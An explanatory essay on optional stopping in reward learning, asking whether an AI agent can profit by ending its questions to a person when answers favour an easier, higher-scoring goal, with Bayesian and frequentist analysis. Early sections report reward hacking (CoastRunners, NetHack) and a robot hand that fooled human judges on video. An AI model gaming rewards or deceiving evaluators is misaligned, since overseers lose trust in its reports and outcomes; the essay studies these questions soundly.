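# Optional stopping in reward learning: can an agent profit by choosing when to stop asking?

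## What is a reward learner, and what does it decide when it stops asking?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns by trial and error to score as high as it can. The reward function is the rule that scores its behaviour. A *reward learner* is an agent that is unsure which reward function it should pursue and learns about it, often by asking a person questions. At some point it has to stop asking and get to work, and in many designs the agent chooses that point based on the answers so far. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*, where an investigator looks at the data as they come in and uses them to decide when to stop. Statisticians have argued since the 1950s over whether the practice corrupts a conclusion, and *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) is a later contribution to that debate. One concern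 in reward learning is that some goals are far easier to score well on than others, so an agent could stop asking just when the answers happen to point to an easy one.

People are bad at writing down what they want, so programmers can't reliably avoid the problem by writing the reward function themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects cases where this went wrong, including the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent on the game's points, assuming that a boat with many points would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. In a 2021 contest based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels, killing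 monsters for points, and made no progress toward the amulet that is the game's goal.

The usual way to fix a written reward function is to add a requirement, test again, and then add another. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives this cycle as the reason researchers turned to agents that learn the reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already treated the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, which an agent should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind. On that view, the true reward function is an unknown fact, and an agent can gather evidence about it as it would about any other.

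One way to learn what a person wants is to ask. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. Users differ on how fast it should move and how far it should stay from obstacles, so the robot shows a person two possible motions and asks which is better. Language models can put such questions in words. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained one to find out a film viewer's tastes, starting with broad topics such as genre and moving on to details such as favourite directors.

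### How an answer changes a probability

The agent's *prior* is the probability it gives each candidate reward function before it receives any answers. The prior may come from earlier experience with the same person. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot that carries a mug of coffee takes its prior from the person's demonstrations. If the person seems to have paid little attention to some feature while demonstrating, such as how close the mug came to someone's body, the robot flattens the prior for that feature so that its questions can settle the matter. This helps when questions are few, and in simulation the adjusted prior beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent.

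After an answer the agent revises its probabilities, and the revised ones are the *posterior*. The revision has to allow for mistakes. A person who must say whether a robot arm should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, to take an example from Bıyık and colleagues, will more or less guess. Researchers therefore model an answer as a matter of chance, in which the better option is likelier to win and the size of the gap in reward fixes how much likelier. For two options A and B, a common formula is

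$$P(\text{person picks A}) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

where R is the person's true reward function. If A is better by about 0.4 on this scale, the person picks it 60 per cent of the time.

With such a model, the learner can use Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each candidate. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one candidate divided by the probability of the other. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the posterior odds as the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if one candidate is true divided by its probability if the other is true. An answer that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

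### The running example

Suppose that a person has one of two reward functions in mind, and call them *easy* and *hard*. The agent starts with no reason to favour either, so each has a prior probability of one half and the prior odds are 1. The agent may ask up to nine questions. Each answer names the true reward function with probability 0.6, independently of the other answers. (Real people who have made a mistake may well repeat it when somebody asks again. The example leaves this out for now.)

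Full success is worth 10 under the easy reward and 1 under the hard one. These figures come from Armstrong and colleagues' example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Work toward the wrong goal is worth nothing. Asking questions carries no penalty, which is unrealistic but rules out the most innocent reason for stopping early, namely to avoid that penalty. The cap of nine questions is more realistic. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without waiting for a request, suggests that users might set an "asking budget".

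Say that the first answer is "easy". A person who wants easy gives this answer with probability 0.6, and a person who wants hard gives it, by mistake, with probability 0.4. So the posterior odds for easy are

$$1 \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 1.5$$

and odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A further answer for "easy" multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, and an answer for "hard" divides them by 1.5. If *a* answers favour easy and *b* favour hard, the odds come to

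$$\frac{0.6^a \times 0.4^b}{0.4^a \times 0.6^b} = 1.5^{\,a-b} = 1.5^{\,k}$$

where *k* is the lead of "easy" over "hard". Only the lead matters. Five answers against four leave the agent exactly as sure as a single answer does, at 0.6, because the four answers on each side cancel. A lead of two gives 0.69, a lead of three 0.77, and nine answers out of nine give 0.97. When "hard" is ahead, *k* is negative and the probability of easy falls below one half: to 0.4 for a deficit of one, and to 0.23 for a deficit of three.

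The agent still needs a *stopping rule*, which determines, for each possible record of answers so far, whether to ask again or stop. "Always ask nine" and "never ask" are both stopping rules. Most proposed rules depend on the answers and are meant to save the person time without causing too many mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues assign a penalty to each question and have the robot stop once even the best available question would bring less information than its penalty. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues have an assistant compare, at every turn, how well it expects to do if it acts now with how well it expects to do if it asks first. They say assistants commonly follow a cruder rule, asking until their uncertainty about the user's intent falls to some threshold. People face the same choice in conversation,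 and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) describes a rational speaker as asking more when uncertainty is high, especially when a mistake would be serious. These are all uncontroversial cases of optional stopping.

Under a different rule, the *suspect policy*, the agent stops the first time "easy" leads by one answer, and otherwise it asks all nine questions. Here are four records this policy can produce, where E is an answer that names the easy reward and H is one that names the hard reward.

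| Answers, in order | Questions asked | Lead of "easy" at the end | Posterior for easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| H E E | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| H H E H E E E | 7 | 1 | 0.60 |
| H H E H E H H E H | 9 | −3 | 0.23 |

It looks like cheating because the agent treats the two candidates unequally. It stops asking as soon as "easy" is ahead, so no later answer can overturn the result, but it keeps asking while "hard" is ahead, which gives "easy" more chances to catch up. Children do the same when they lose a coin toss and call for best of three, then best of five. The agent also appears to have a motive, since success under the easy reward is worth ten times as much.

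Yet it is hard to say what the agent does wrong. The person answers honestly, though four in ten answers are wrong. The agent records every answer and weights each one correctly using Bayes' rule. Other examples of agents interfering with human judgment are much clearer. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people judged on video. It learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be gripping the object without ever touching it. The forum post *rigged reward learning* imagines a domestic robot with a switch for tidying or cooking, where cooking pays more and the robot sets the switch itself. Under the suspect policy, the agent doesn't create a false appearance or set a switch, and controls only how many answers it gets.

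A second agent could plan from the start to ask exactly three questions and happen to hear "hard", "easy", "easy". Bayes' rule would also give it 0.6, since the calculation above doesn't include the stopping rule. Either that calculation is missing something that makes the first agent's 0.6 less trustworthy, or both results deserve the same trust and the feeling that the first agent cheated needs another explanation.

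### Three ways to judge the agent

Whether the agent gains from the suspect policy depends on how we measure gain, and is a separate question from whether 0.6 is the right number. There are at least three possible measures, and the answer differs among them. A single unlucky run is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the person wants the hard reward, the first answer is "easy" by mistake, and the agent stops there and fully achieves the easy goal.

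The run scores 0 when judged by what the person really wants. This is the standard in an *assistance game*, a model in which an agent and a person share one reward function that only the person knows at first. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used this model in *AssistanceZero* to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house they have in mind. The assistant's performance depends on the true reward, regardless of the feedback it gets along the way, and they argue that this removes the incentive to deceive the person. In the running example, such an agent scores 10 if the person wants easy and the agent achieves easy, 1 if the person wants hard and the agent achieves hard, and 0 if the two differ.

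The same run can score a full 10 if it is judged by the reward the agent ends up learning. Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy this way, as the expected reward under "the reward function ultimately learnt". They count as a learning process any rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions once the history of actions and observations is complete. One such rule is to adopt whichever candidate has more answers in its favor when the questions stop. An agent with that rule adopts easy after its single answer and scores the full 10 under easy. What the person wanted at the outset affects the score only through the answers, and the agent decides how many answers it collects.

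The agent may instead need permission from an overseer, who grants it once the probability of easy, given the evidence so far, reaches some threshold. The overseer reads the complete record and applies Bayes' rule correctly. In the unlucky run, the agent gets permission after one question if the threshold is 0.6, but not if it is 0.75, because that takes a lead of three. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) models a similar arrangement in economics. One party decides how much evidence to collect, all of it becomes public immediately, and a second party with conflicting interests then acts on it. A University of Southern California news release illustrates the model with a chairperson who calls the vote when the committee's mood leans a certain way, which limits what every member, including the chairperson, can learn about the issue.

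## Why do statisticians disagree about stopping when the data look good?

The case against optional stopping grew out of the significance test, a standard way of deciding whether an experiment has found anything. The researcher starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is nothing to find, such as that a drug has no benefit or a coin is fair. The researcher then calculates a *p value*, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. If p is below 0.05, the researcher calls the result significant and rejects the null hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is true, this happens in 5 per cent of experiments in the long run, which is the test's *error rate*. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (Colling and Szűcs, 2018) warns against the common misreading that a p value of 0.01 means the effect is 99 per cent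 likely to be real. Statisticians who judge methods by their long-run error rates are called *frequentists*, and most of them think that optional stopping can ruin an experiment.

### What repeated looks do to the error rate

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate holds only if the researcher tests once. Colling and Szűcs imagine a researcher, Alice, who collects ten observations and gets p = 0.10. She then adds observations one at a time, testing after each, until p drops below 0.05 at the twentieth. Each extra test gives her another chance of a false alarm. They also simulated this procedure with up to 1,000 observations and no real effect. About 46 per cent of the 10,000 runs produced a significant result, and half of those results came within 56 observations.

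Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the general pattern in 1969. The table gives their figures for normally distributed measurements, as reported in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003) and the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*.

| Number of looks at the data | Chance of a significant result when the null hypothesis is true |
|---|---|
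| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.4% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

The rise slows because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. With yes-or-no data it is slower still, reaching 22.7 per cent at 100 looks, partly because the first five answers can't give a significant result in a two-sided test, even if they all agree.

But the rise never stops. Let S be the sum of n measurements that average zero under the null hypothesis and have a standard deviation of 1. The test rejects the null hypothesis when

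$$|S_n| > 1.96\sqrt{n}$$

A theorem called the *law of the iterated logarithm* describes how far such a sum strays from zero. With probability 1, it keeps coming back to within any chosen percentage of

$$\sqrt{2n \ln \ln n}$$

however long the experiment runs. Divide by √n, as the test does, and the size of these excursions is √(2 ln ln n), which grows without limit. They must eventually pass 1.96, or any other fixed threshold. So a researcher who never gives up is certain to reject a true null hypothesis in the end, and statisticians call this sampling to a *foregone conclusion*. The end may be a long way off, though. The expression √(2 ln ln n) is about 1.97 when n is 1,000, and it doesn't reach 3 until n has forty digits.

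Frequentists can still look early if they plan for it and demand stronger results at each look. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a case where ten looks push the error rate to nearly 20 per cent, and a threshold of 1.07 per cent at each look brings it back to 5 per cent. Pfizer and BioNTech planned five analyses of their covid vaccine trial on this principle. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024; revised October 2025) studies online experiments that compare two versions of something and may run indefinitely. It shows that the required significance level can't stay constant in such an experiment, though it can come as close to constant as one likes.

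### Two plans, one set of flies

All of these remedies make the meaning of the data depend on the researcher's plan for collecting them. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, illustrates this with two experiments on whether half the fruit flies in a population have white eyes. One researcher plans to catch twelve flies, and the other plans to continue until she has caught three with red eyes. Both finish with nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed flies. The first gets a p value of 0.07 and the second gets 0.03, so only the second can reject the null hypothesis.

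The difference comes from the researchers' plans, not from anything they saw. A p value covers all results "at least as extreme" as the real one, including results that never happened, and the two plans allowed different results. The first researcher would have stopped at twelve flies whatever happened, while the second might have caught thirty before finding the third red-eyed one.

Now let θ be the true share of white-eyed flies. The probability of nine white-eyed and three red-eyed flies is

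$$220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3 \quad\text{under the first plan, and}\quad 55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3 \quad\text{under the second.}$$

The second number is smaller because the last fly has to be red-eyed, which rules out many of the possible orders. But neither 220 nor 55 depends on θ, so they cancel when we calculate how much better one value of θ explains the flies than another, and both researchers get the same answer.

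The *likelihood principle* generalises this. According to this principle, two results are equivalent evidence about a set of hypotheses if their probabilities under those hypotheses differ only by a constant factor. It implies the *stopping rule principle*, that the evidence from a finished experiment does not depend on the rule that ended it. Fletcher restricts the stopping rule principle to *noninformative* rules, where the decision to stop depends on the unknown truth only through the recorded data. This excludes, for example, stopping because a colleague revealed the answer.

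### From card guessing to the 1959 discussion

In 1940, William Feller considered whether some results of extrasensory perception experiments, in which people tried to guess cards, might come from stopping at a favourable moment. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, wrote that until recently statistical theory had covered only samples whose size and composition the investigator fixed completely in advance. Robbins and, two years later, Francis Anscombe discussed how enough sampling can make almost anything significant. Anscombe also noticed that the stopping rule does not change likelihoods or the posteriors calculated from them.

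George Barnard suggested in 1947 that the stopping rule was irrelevant. Leonard Savage heard the idea from him in conversation in 1952 and thought it a scandal that a professional could propose something so plainly wrong. Savage later became its best-known advocate, and by 1959 he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it. A group of statisticians debated his views in London that summer, and *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) records the discussion.

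Savage gave the example of a researcher who finds six red-eyed flies in a hundred and admits to stopping there because six seemed enough to overthrow a popular theory that the share was about 1 per cent. Savage thought the admission did not change the evidence. A share of 6 per cent makes this result about 357 times as probable as a share of 1 per cent does, and the reason for stopping does not affect that ratio. He agreed that a persistent experimenter can reach any significance level, but he thought this was a flaw in significance levels as a measure of evidence, not in the data.

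Peter Armitage accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite conclusion. He told the meeting that if a man deliberately stopped once his results had strayed far enough from the hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He also asked whether Bayesians had the same problem. If the prior for some quantity is very spread out, an average two standard errors from zero puts zero far out in the tail of the posterior, just as it makes zero fail a significance test. Someone who samples for long enough should be able to push zero as far into the tail as they like.

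Savage replied that this was impossible, "just as surely as it is impossible to build a perpetual-motion machine". He asked the meeting to imagine an urn that holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and repeats, hoping to convince others that red is in the majority. Each red ball multiplies the odds of a red majority by 3, and each black ball divides them by 3. To push the odds past ten times their starting value, the person must draw red three more times than black. If black is really in the majority, the probability of ever doing so is 1/27, even with unlimited draws.

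Armitage's case is harder. Savage conceded that if the true value is very slightly negative, a determined sampler is almost sure to convince an observer that it is positive. He replied that the observer had started out nearly certain that the value wasn't so close to zero, and so should expect this kind of deception to be rare.

David Cox objected to that starting point. Suppose a long experiment ends with an average so close to zero that the true value must be either exactly zero or in a narrow band beside it. A smooth prior gave that band very little probability before the experiment began, so the analysis was partly biased towards zero from the start. Cox wanted to know whether the data were consistent with zero, and thought the Bayesian calculation answered a different question. Savage granted that the usual priors were often poor models of what people believe, but he didn't think this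 justified a method that conflicts with every possible prior.

Barnard, meanwhile, had partly retreated from the view that the stopping rule is irrelevant. He still held it for cases where an investigator is choosing among fully specified hypotheses. But when there is only one hypothesis and no stated alternative, Bayes' rule can't be applied, and he now thought the stopping rule mattered. Suppose somebody sets out to demonstrate extrasensory perception and vows to continue until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. Barnard would look at how long it took, and if it took a long time, he would consider the result very weak evidence. Savage answered that this case had a clear alternative, a score slightly higher than chance.

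The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks Barnard's distinction matters. In *StatSci and PhilSci* (2012), she criticises defenders of the likelihood principle for generalising from simple contests between two exact hypotheses, where the principle causes no trouble, to all other cases. The reward learner in the running example faces one of these simple contests, because it has two candidates, easy and hard, and an exact probability for every answer under each. Even Barnard's 1959 position implies that it should ignore its stopping rule.

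In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage presented the principle to psychologists. Fletcher quotes their advice that a researcher doesn't need a plan for when to stop. They considered it fine to stop when tired, when the telephone rings, when the money runs out, or on a casual impression that the data are sufficient to prove the researcher's point.

### Does the plan belong to the evidence?

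The best-known argument for the principle, which Barnard gave Savage in 1952, is that the people who have to judge an experiment can't see what the experimenter intended to do. If two colleagues run an experiment together but privately have different plans for ending it, it seems absurd that the same data should be significant for one and not for the other. Many experimenters couldn't say what they would have done if the results had come out differently.

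Savage was never comfortable with this argument, and with reason, since people can write their plans down and an agent's stopping rule might be readable in its code. A better argument works even when everyone knows the plan. In the running example, the record "hard", "easy", "easy" gave 0.6 both under the suspect policy and under a plan to ask three questions. Both plans required the agent to stop after those three answers and not before, so the record is equally probable under both, whatever the person wants. The stopping rule adds no further information, because anyone with the record and the rule could have predicted when the agent would stop without knowing what the person wants.

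Mayo denies that her side is concerned with intentions at all. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), she replies that a stopping rule affects what a test can detect, and that this shows up in the test's error probabilities. On her account, data support a claim only if the procedure had a good chance of finding contrary results if the claim were false. A researcher who keeps testing until something is significant has almost no chance of finding them, so a significant result is very little evidence for the claim. In a passage reproduced in *Lucien Le Cam* (2013), Mayo describes the freedom that Bayesians advertise as freedom to do what a statistician who cares about error would consider sinful.

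Fletcher restates the objection without p values, so that a Bayesian can't dismiss it as a quarrel about significance tests. Suppose the share of white-eyed flies is either 50 or 60 per cent. A researcher stops as soon as the flies caught so far favour 60 per cent, or after seven flies if they never do. If the true share is 50 per cent, the experiment still ends with evidence for 60 per cent in about 73 per cent of runs. For a researcher who always catches just one fly, that happens in only 50 per cent of runs. Yet if both researchers stop after one white-eyed fly, their evidence is equal under the stopping rule principle.

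The suspect policy works almost exactly like this, except that its limit is nine questions instead of seven flies. If the person wants the hard reward, the agent finishes with "easy" ahead 59 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an agent that always asks one question and 27 per cent for one that always asks nine. So by Mayo's standard the suspect policy is a bad way to find out whether the person wants the hard reward.

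However, the policy also makes "easy" more likely to be ahead when the person does want easy. That happens 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single question. 88 is one and a half times 59, the same ratio that the agent used to get its posterior of 0.6. A Bayesian can therefore accept every error rate in the previous paragraph and still see nothing wrong with the 0.6.

Fletcher notes that everyone in the debate considers reliability important when designing an experiment. They disagree about whether it still matters once the data are in. Some Bayesians reply to Mayo that a sensible person would never choose a misleading stopping rule. Fletcher finds this unhelpful to a reader who has to interpret an experiment that someone else has already run, perhaps with a misleading stopping rule. A reward learner's overseer is in the same position, because the overseer has to interpret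 results from an experiment the agent designed.

### Mayo, Kadane and Steel

In a 1996 book, Mayo used Armitage's example to argue that Bayesians who ignore stopping rules can reach foregone conclusions. In the same year, Joseph Kadane and colleagues showed that they can't if their priors obey the ordinary rules of probability, including countable additivity. This rule requires the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities to add up properly, and a prior spread evenly over all the numbers breaks it. With a prior that obeys these rules, the chance of ever reaching strong evidence for a false hypothesis is limited, and the limit is lower for stronger evidence.

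That answers the charge that a Bayesian may be *certain* to go wrong. Mayo and Michael Kruse, in a 2001 paper that Fletcher quotes, said that certainty had never been the main problem. They objected that ignoring the stopping rule can lead to a high probability of error, with no sign of it in the interpretation of the data. A high ceiling doesn't answer this objection, as the 59 per cent in the running example shows.

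Daniel Steel pointed out in 2003 that the usual way of framing this exchange assumes that equal posteriors mean equal support for a hypothesis. Bayes' rule guarantees that two experiments with proportional likelihoods lead from the same prior to the same posterior, but support needs its own definition, and Bayesians have proposed several. The stopping rule makes no difference under the common measures, which depend only on the prior and the posterior. It can matter under others, such as one that compares the probability of a hypothesis given the result with its probability given that the result did *not* occur. That comparison depends on how probable the result was overall, and nine white-eyed and three red-eyed flies are four times as probable under the first researcher's plan as under the second's.

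Steel's point makes the dispute less of a clash between two schools, since a Bayesian could in principle care about stopping rules. But it doesn't help much with worries about the reward learner, because the agent acts on its posterior, which is the same whichever measure of support one prefers. Fletcher concludes that anyone who accepts the stopping rule principle must deny that reliability has even a minimal bearing on how well data confirm a hypothesis. He calls this biting a bullet, though many Bayesians would readily accept it.

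### Psychology's crisis, and what to hold fixed

The dispute began to matter in practice in the early 2010s, when psychologists came to doubt many of their own published findings. One trigger was Daryl Bem's 2011 study reporting evidence for extrasensory perception, the subject that had worried Feller seventy years before. Critics listed *questionable research practices*, habits that make false positives more likely, and optional stopping was among the most frequent. Colling and Szűcs report that people are often surprised to learn that it is forbidden. If there is no effect, a p value near 0.02 is as common as one near 0.87, but to someone who expects large p values in that case, checking as the data come in looks harmless.

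The stopping rule principle was part of the reason some reformers wanted psychologists to switch to Bayesian methods. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended it in 2014 with simulations in which Bayesian odds meant the same thing with or without optional stopping. But Mayo quotes Bayesian advocates of *default* priors who concede that these priors can violate the principle. Default priors are calculated from the statistical model and aren't meant to express anyone's opinion. The model includes the design of the experiment, so the priors can change with the stopping rule.

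The disagreement is especially clear in the comments on *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman. One commenter had simulated thousands of experiments with a true effect of exactly zero and found that optional stopping could make a wrong conclusion more than fifteen times as likely. Another replied that this was the wrong test because nobody who runs a real experiment knows that the effect is zero. In that simulation, a researcher who skipped the experiment and announced "zero" would always be right. The second commenter thought a fair test would draw the true effect from the prior in each run, then check how often the conclusions are right.

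The first commenter was not persuaded. He argued that the truth doesn't vary from run to run, and that Bayesians are immune to optional stopping only if the prior matches the actual distribution of effects and the rest of the model is correct. He didn't expect those conditions to hold outside a simulation.

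## Why does a Bayesian posterior stay calibrated when the data decide when to stop?

The suspect policy is simple enough for us to carry out the second commenter's test exactly, drawing a new truth from the prior in each run.

Suppose the agent questions 100,000 people, half of whom want the easy reward and half the hard one. As before, six in ten answers are right. The agent stops as soon as "easy" leads by one, or after nine answers if that never happens. On average, the people divide up like this:

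| Final lead of "easy" | People who want easy | People who want hard | Share who want easy | Agent's posterior for easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44,123 | 29,415 | 60% | 0.60 |
| −1 | 2,787 | 4,180 | 40% | 0.40 |
| −3 | 2,123 | 7,166 | 23% | 0.23 |
| −5 | 796 | 6,047 | 12% | 0.12 |
| −7 | 157 | 2,687 | 6% | 0.06 |
| −9 | 13 | 504 | 3% | 0.03 |

The last two columns agree in every row. Statisticians call probabilities *calibrated* when they match frequencies in this way, so that of all the cases given 60 per cent, 60 per cent are true. The agent stops on "easy" in 73.5 per cent of runs, and the person really does want easy in exactly 60 per cent of those. In the other 26.5 per cent of runs, the person wants easy 22.2 per cent of the time. The weighted average is

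$$0.735 \times 0.600 + 0.265 \times 0.222 = 0.50$$

which is the prior. So the agent can stop at the first favourable moment and still be right exactly as often as it expects to be.

### The stopping rule cancels

We saw that the record "hard", "easy", "easy" gives the same posterior under the suspect policy as under a plan to ask three questions. Both plans were certain to stop after that record. An agent might also stop at random, or become more likely to stop as the record improves. Gandenberger (2018) writes out the general case in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*.

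Let *c* be the probability that the agent asks another question, given the record so far. To finish with exactly "hard", "easy", "easy", the agent has to ask a first question, hear "hard", choose to go on, hear "easy", choose to go on, hear "easy" again, and then stop. If the person wants easy, the probability of all this is

$$c(\text{none}) \times 0.4 \times c(\text{H}) \times 0.6 \times c(\text{HE}) \times 0.6 \times \bigl(1-c(\text{HEE})\bigr)$$

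and if the person wants hard, it is

$$c(\text{none}) \times 0.6 \times c(\text{H}) \times 0.4 \times c(\text{HE}) \times 0.4 \times \bigl(1-c(\text{HEE})\bigr)$$

The factors with *c* are the same in both lines, because the agent can base its choice on the record but has no other access to what the person wants. They cancel when we divide the first line by the second, leaving 0.144/0.096, or 1.5.

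Under the suspect policy, these factors multiply to 1. For an agent that tosses a coin after every answer to decide whether to continue, they multiply to one eighth. That agent finishes with this record an eighth as often as one following the suspect policy, whichever reward the person wants, so its odds are also 1.5.

A biased stopping rule can still cancel out of the posterior. In Gandenberger's example, a drug-company scientist who owns shares in the company stops her trial once the results favour the drug. Her rule treats the two hypotheses very differently, but it is noninformative because it uses only the recorded results. It would be informative to a regulator who suspected that she had run an unreported pilot study and would risk such a rule only if the pilot had gone badly. Her choice of rule would then be evidence about the drug beyond the recorded results.

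Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof that takes us from single records to the table. In the running example, the record "easy" is 1.5 times as probable if the person wants easy as if the person wants hard. The same is true of "hard, easy, easy" and every other record that ends with "easy" ahead by one. Any group of these records is therefore also 1.5 times as probable if the person wants easy. If equal numbers of people want each reward, 60 per cent of the records in the group must come from people who want easy.

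The stopping rule determines which records go into the pile, and so its size. But it can't change the proportions in the pile, because every record with that lead has the same ratio.

### Why the agent can't expect to raise its own probability

Calibration is a fact about runs that have finished. We can also ask, before each question, what the agent expects the answer to do to its posterior. Say it is at 0.6. The next answer will be "easy" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which would take the posterior up to 0.692. Otherwise the answer will be "hard", and the posterior will drop back to 0.5. The average is

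$$0.52 \times 0.692 + 0.48 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

so the agent expects, on average, to stay where it is.

This holds for any kind of answer. Write *x* for a possible answer, and let all the probabilities take into account what the agent already knows. To get the expected posterior, we multiply the posterior after each *x* by the probability of that *x*, and add up:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{P(\text{easy})\,P(x \mid \text{easy})}{P(x)} = P(\text{easy})\sum_x P(x \mid \text{easy}) = P(\text{easy})$$

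The last step works because the probabilities of all the possible answers add up to 1. The posterior probability is therefore a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known now, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is another example.

The *optional stopping theorem* extends this from one step to a whole run. Let M be a martingale that starts at M₀, and let τ be the step at which somebody stops, chosen using only what has happened so far. Then, under suitable conditions,

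$$E[M_\tau] = M_0$$

It is enough that the number of steps has a fixed limit, or that the process is certain to stop eventually and M stays within a fixed range while it runs.

The theorem needs conditions. Suppose a gambler bets £1 on each toss of a fair coin and stops once she is £1 ahead. With unlimited credit and time, she is certain to get there, so her expected gain is £1 even though every bet is fair. But her debts along the way can be of any size. If she must also stop when she is £9 down, she wins £1 nine times in ten and loses £9 the tenth time, so her expected gain is zero.

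A posterior can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the agent is like the gambler with limited credit. It can arrange to win often, but only by losing more when it loses. Under the suspect policy, the posterior rises by 10 percentage points in 73.5 per cent of runs and falls by an average of 27.8 points in the rest, so the gains and losses balance on average.

Even if we look only at people who want hard, instead of averaging over them and people who want easy, the expected posterior for hard is at least as high as its prior. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* contains a proof that the same holds for whichever hypothesis is true, and that the expected posterior is strictly higher than the prior unless the evidence is useless.

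The same reasoning applies to the suspect policy if we treat the agent's whole record as one piece of evidence. When the person wants hard, "easy" finishes ahead in 59 per cent of runs, but the agent's probability for hard rises from 50 to 56.4 per cent on average. It falls only to 40 per cent in the runs that stop on "easy", and rises to 77 per cent or more in most of the others. If the agent always asked nine questions, its probability for hard would end at 64.0 per cent on average. Stopping early gives the agent less information, but it doesn't push the agent's beliefs away from the truth on average.

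### How often can an agent reach its target?

The martingale property also limits how often anyone can sample their way to a desired conclusion. Suppose the agent starts with probability *p* for easy and keeps asking until its posterior reaches a higher target *q*, however long that takes. In the runs where it succeeds, it ends at *q* or above. In the others its posterior can't be less than 0. The average over all runs has to be *p*, so

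$$p \ge q \times P(\text{reach } q), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P(\text{reach } q) \le \frac{p}{q}$$

(Some runs may never stop. A bounded martingale settles towards a limit in such a run, and the argument uses that limit as the final value.)

Now take the case where easy is false. By calibration, easy is false in at most a fraction 1 − *q* of the runs that reach *q*. So runs in which easy is false and the agent still reaches *q* make up at most (1 − *q*) × *p*/*q* of the total. Easy is false in 1 − *p* of all runs, and dividing by this gives

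$$P(\text{reach } q \mid \text{easy is false}) \le \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

These bounds go back to Kerridge in 1963 and to the 1996 paper by Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld. They make Savage's remark about perpetual-motion machines quantitative.

In the running example *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, so the bounds are 5/6 and 2/3. If we lift the limit of nine questions, the suspect policy meets both exactly. When the person wants easy, "easy" is certain to take the lead eventually. When the person wants hard, "easy" takes the lead in 2/3 of runs, and in the rest the lead of "hard" grows without limit. The average of 1 and 2/3 is 5/6. The policy meets the bounds exactly because a lead of one puts the posterior at exactly 0.6 and the posterior sinks towards 0 in the unsuccessful runs.

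*Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) proves the bound for a false hypothesis in a different way, which may be easier to remember. The proof considers every record at which the agent could stop with odds of at least 1.5 for easy. If easy is true, the probabilities of these records add up to at most 1. Each record is at most 2/3 as probable if easy is false, so their probabilities then add up to at most 2/3, whatever rule the agent used.

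The bound is tighter for higher targets:

| Target posterior for easy | Lead needed | Upper bound when easy is false | Actual chance when easy is false, with unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| 0.99 | 12 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In the last three rows, the actual chances are below the bound because the posterior moves in jumps and overshoots the target. The same thing happens with Savage's urn in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Savage says that general principles make the chance of failure at least 9/10, while the exact chance is 26/27, because the odds jump from 9 to 27 times their starting value and skip the target of 10.

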